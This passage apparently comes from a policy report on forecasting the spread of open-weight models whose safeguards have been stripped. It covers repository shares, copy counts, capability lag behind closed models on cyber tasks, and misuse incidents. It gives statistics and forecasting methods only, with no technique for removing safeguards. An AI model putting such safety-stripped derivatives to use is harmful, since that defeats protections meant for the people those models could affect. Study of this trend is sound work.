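| Arrival of a dangerous capability | Neither from the graph, with a rough rule from outside it | The delay between closed and open-weight models |
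| Misuse incidents | Neither | None |

Forecasts of base families look promising over short periods. In 10a Labs' data, the Chinese share of new stripped repositories stayed between 43% and 55% from the second quarter of 2025 onward, so using the previous quarter's share as the forecast would have been wrong by at most 12 percentage points each time. The same method would have done badly over longer periods, since the share had risen from 1% to 55% in five quarters.

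The popularity baseline might do worse here. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models accounted for 70% of all new derivatives in February 2026, well above their share of stripped repositories. But Lambert and Brand leave out most quantized copies and 10a Labs includes them, so a fair test would have to count all derivatives and stripped repositories the same way. Both baselines are limited to families that already exist.

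Forecasts of how often a model will be copied could start from its producer's record. The largest producer's originals averaged 9.4 copies from other accounts, so the overall average of 2.4 would probably be far too low for that producer's next model. A team could estimate each producer's average from models published before a freeze date, forecast how many copies later models gain in 90 days, and check whether adding the first week's count improves the score. The hub has all the necessary dates.

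Monthly totals are harder to forecast because they depend on how many people decide to strip models. In quiet periods the recent rate may be a good forecast, and nobody has shown that a network diffusion model would be more accurate. The test after October 2025 is a reason to distrust any narrow forecast range more than a month or two ahead.

A lineage graph alone can't forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, because that depends on what developers build and the graph contains no capability scores. A rough rule can be based on estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute, which put open-weight models 4 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, with the shorter delays more recent. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January, an open-weight model might match it between May and November, and a stripped version could follow within days. No one has published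 a back-test of this rule, and the delay it relies on has already changed once. The rule also doesn't predict when a closed model will first gain the ability.

Misuse incidents are the hardest target to forecast because no dated list of crimes identifies the model used in each. Forecasters therefore have no past data to fit and no agreed outcome to score their forecasts against. Even a correct prediction that reported cases will rise would be hard to interpret, since the number could go up just because police had started checking suspects' computers for these models.
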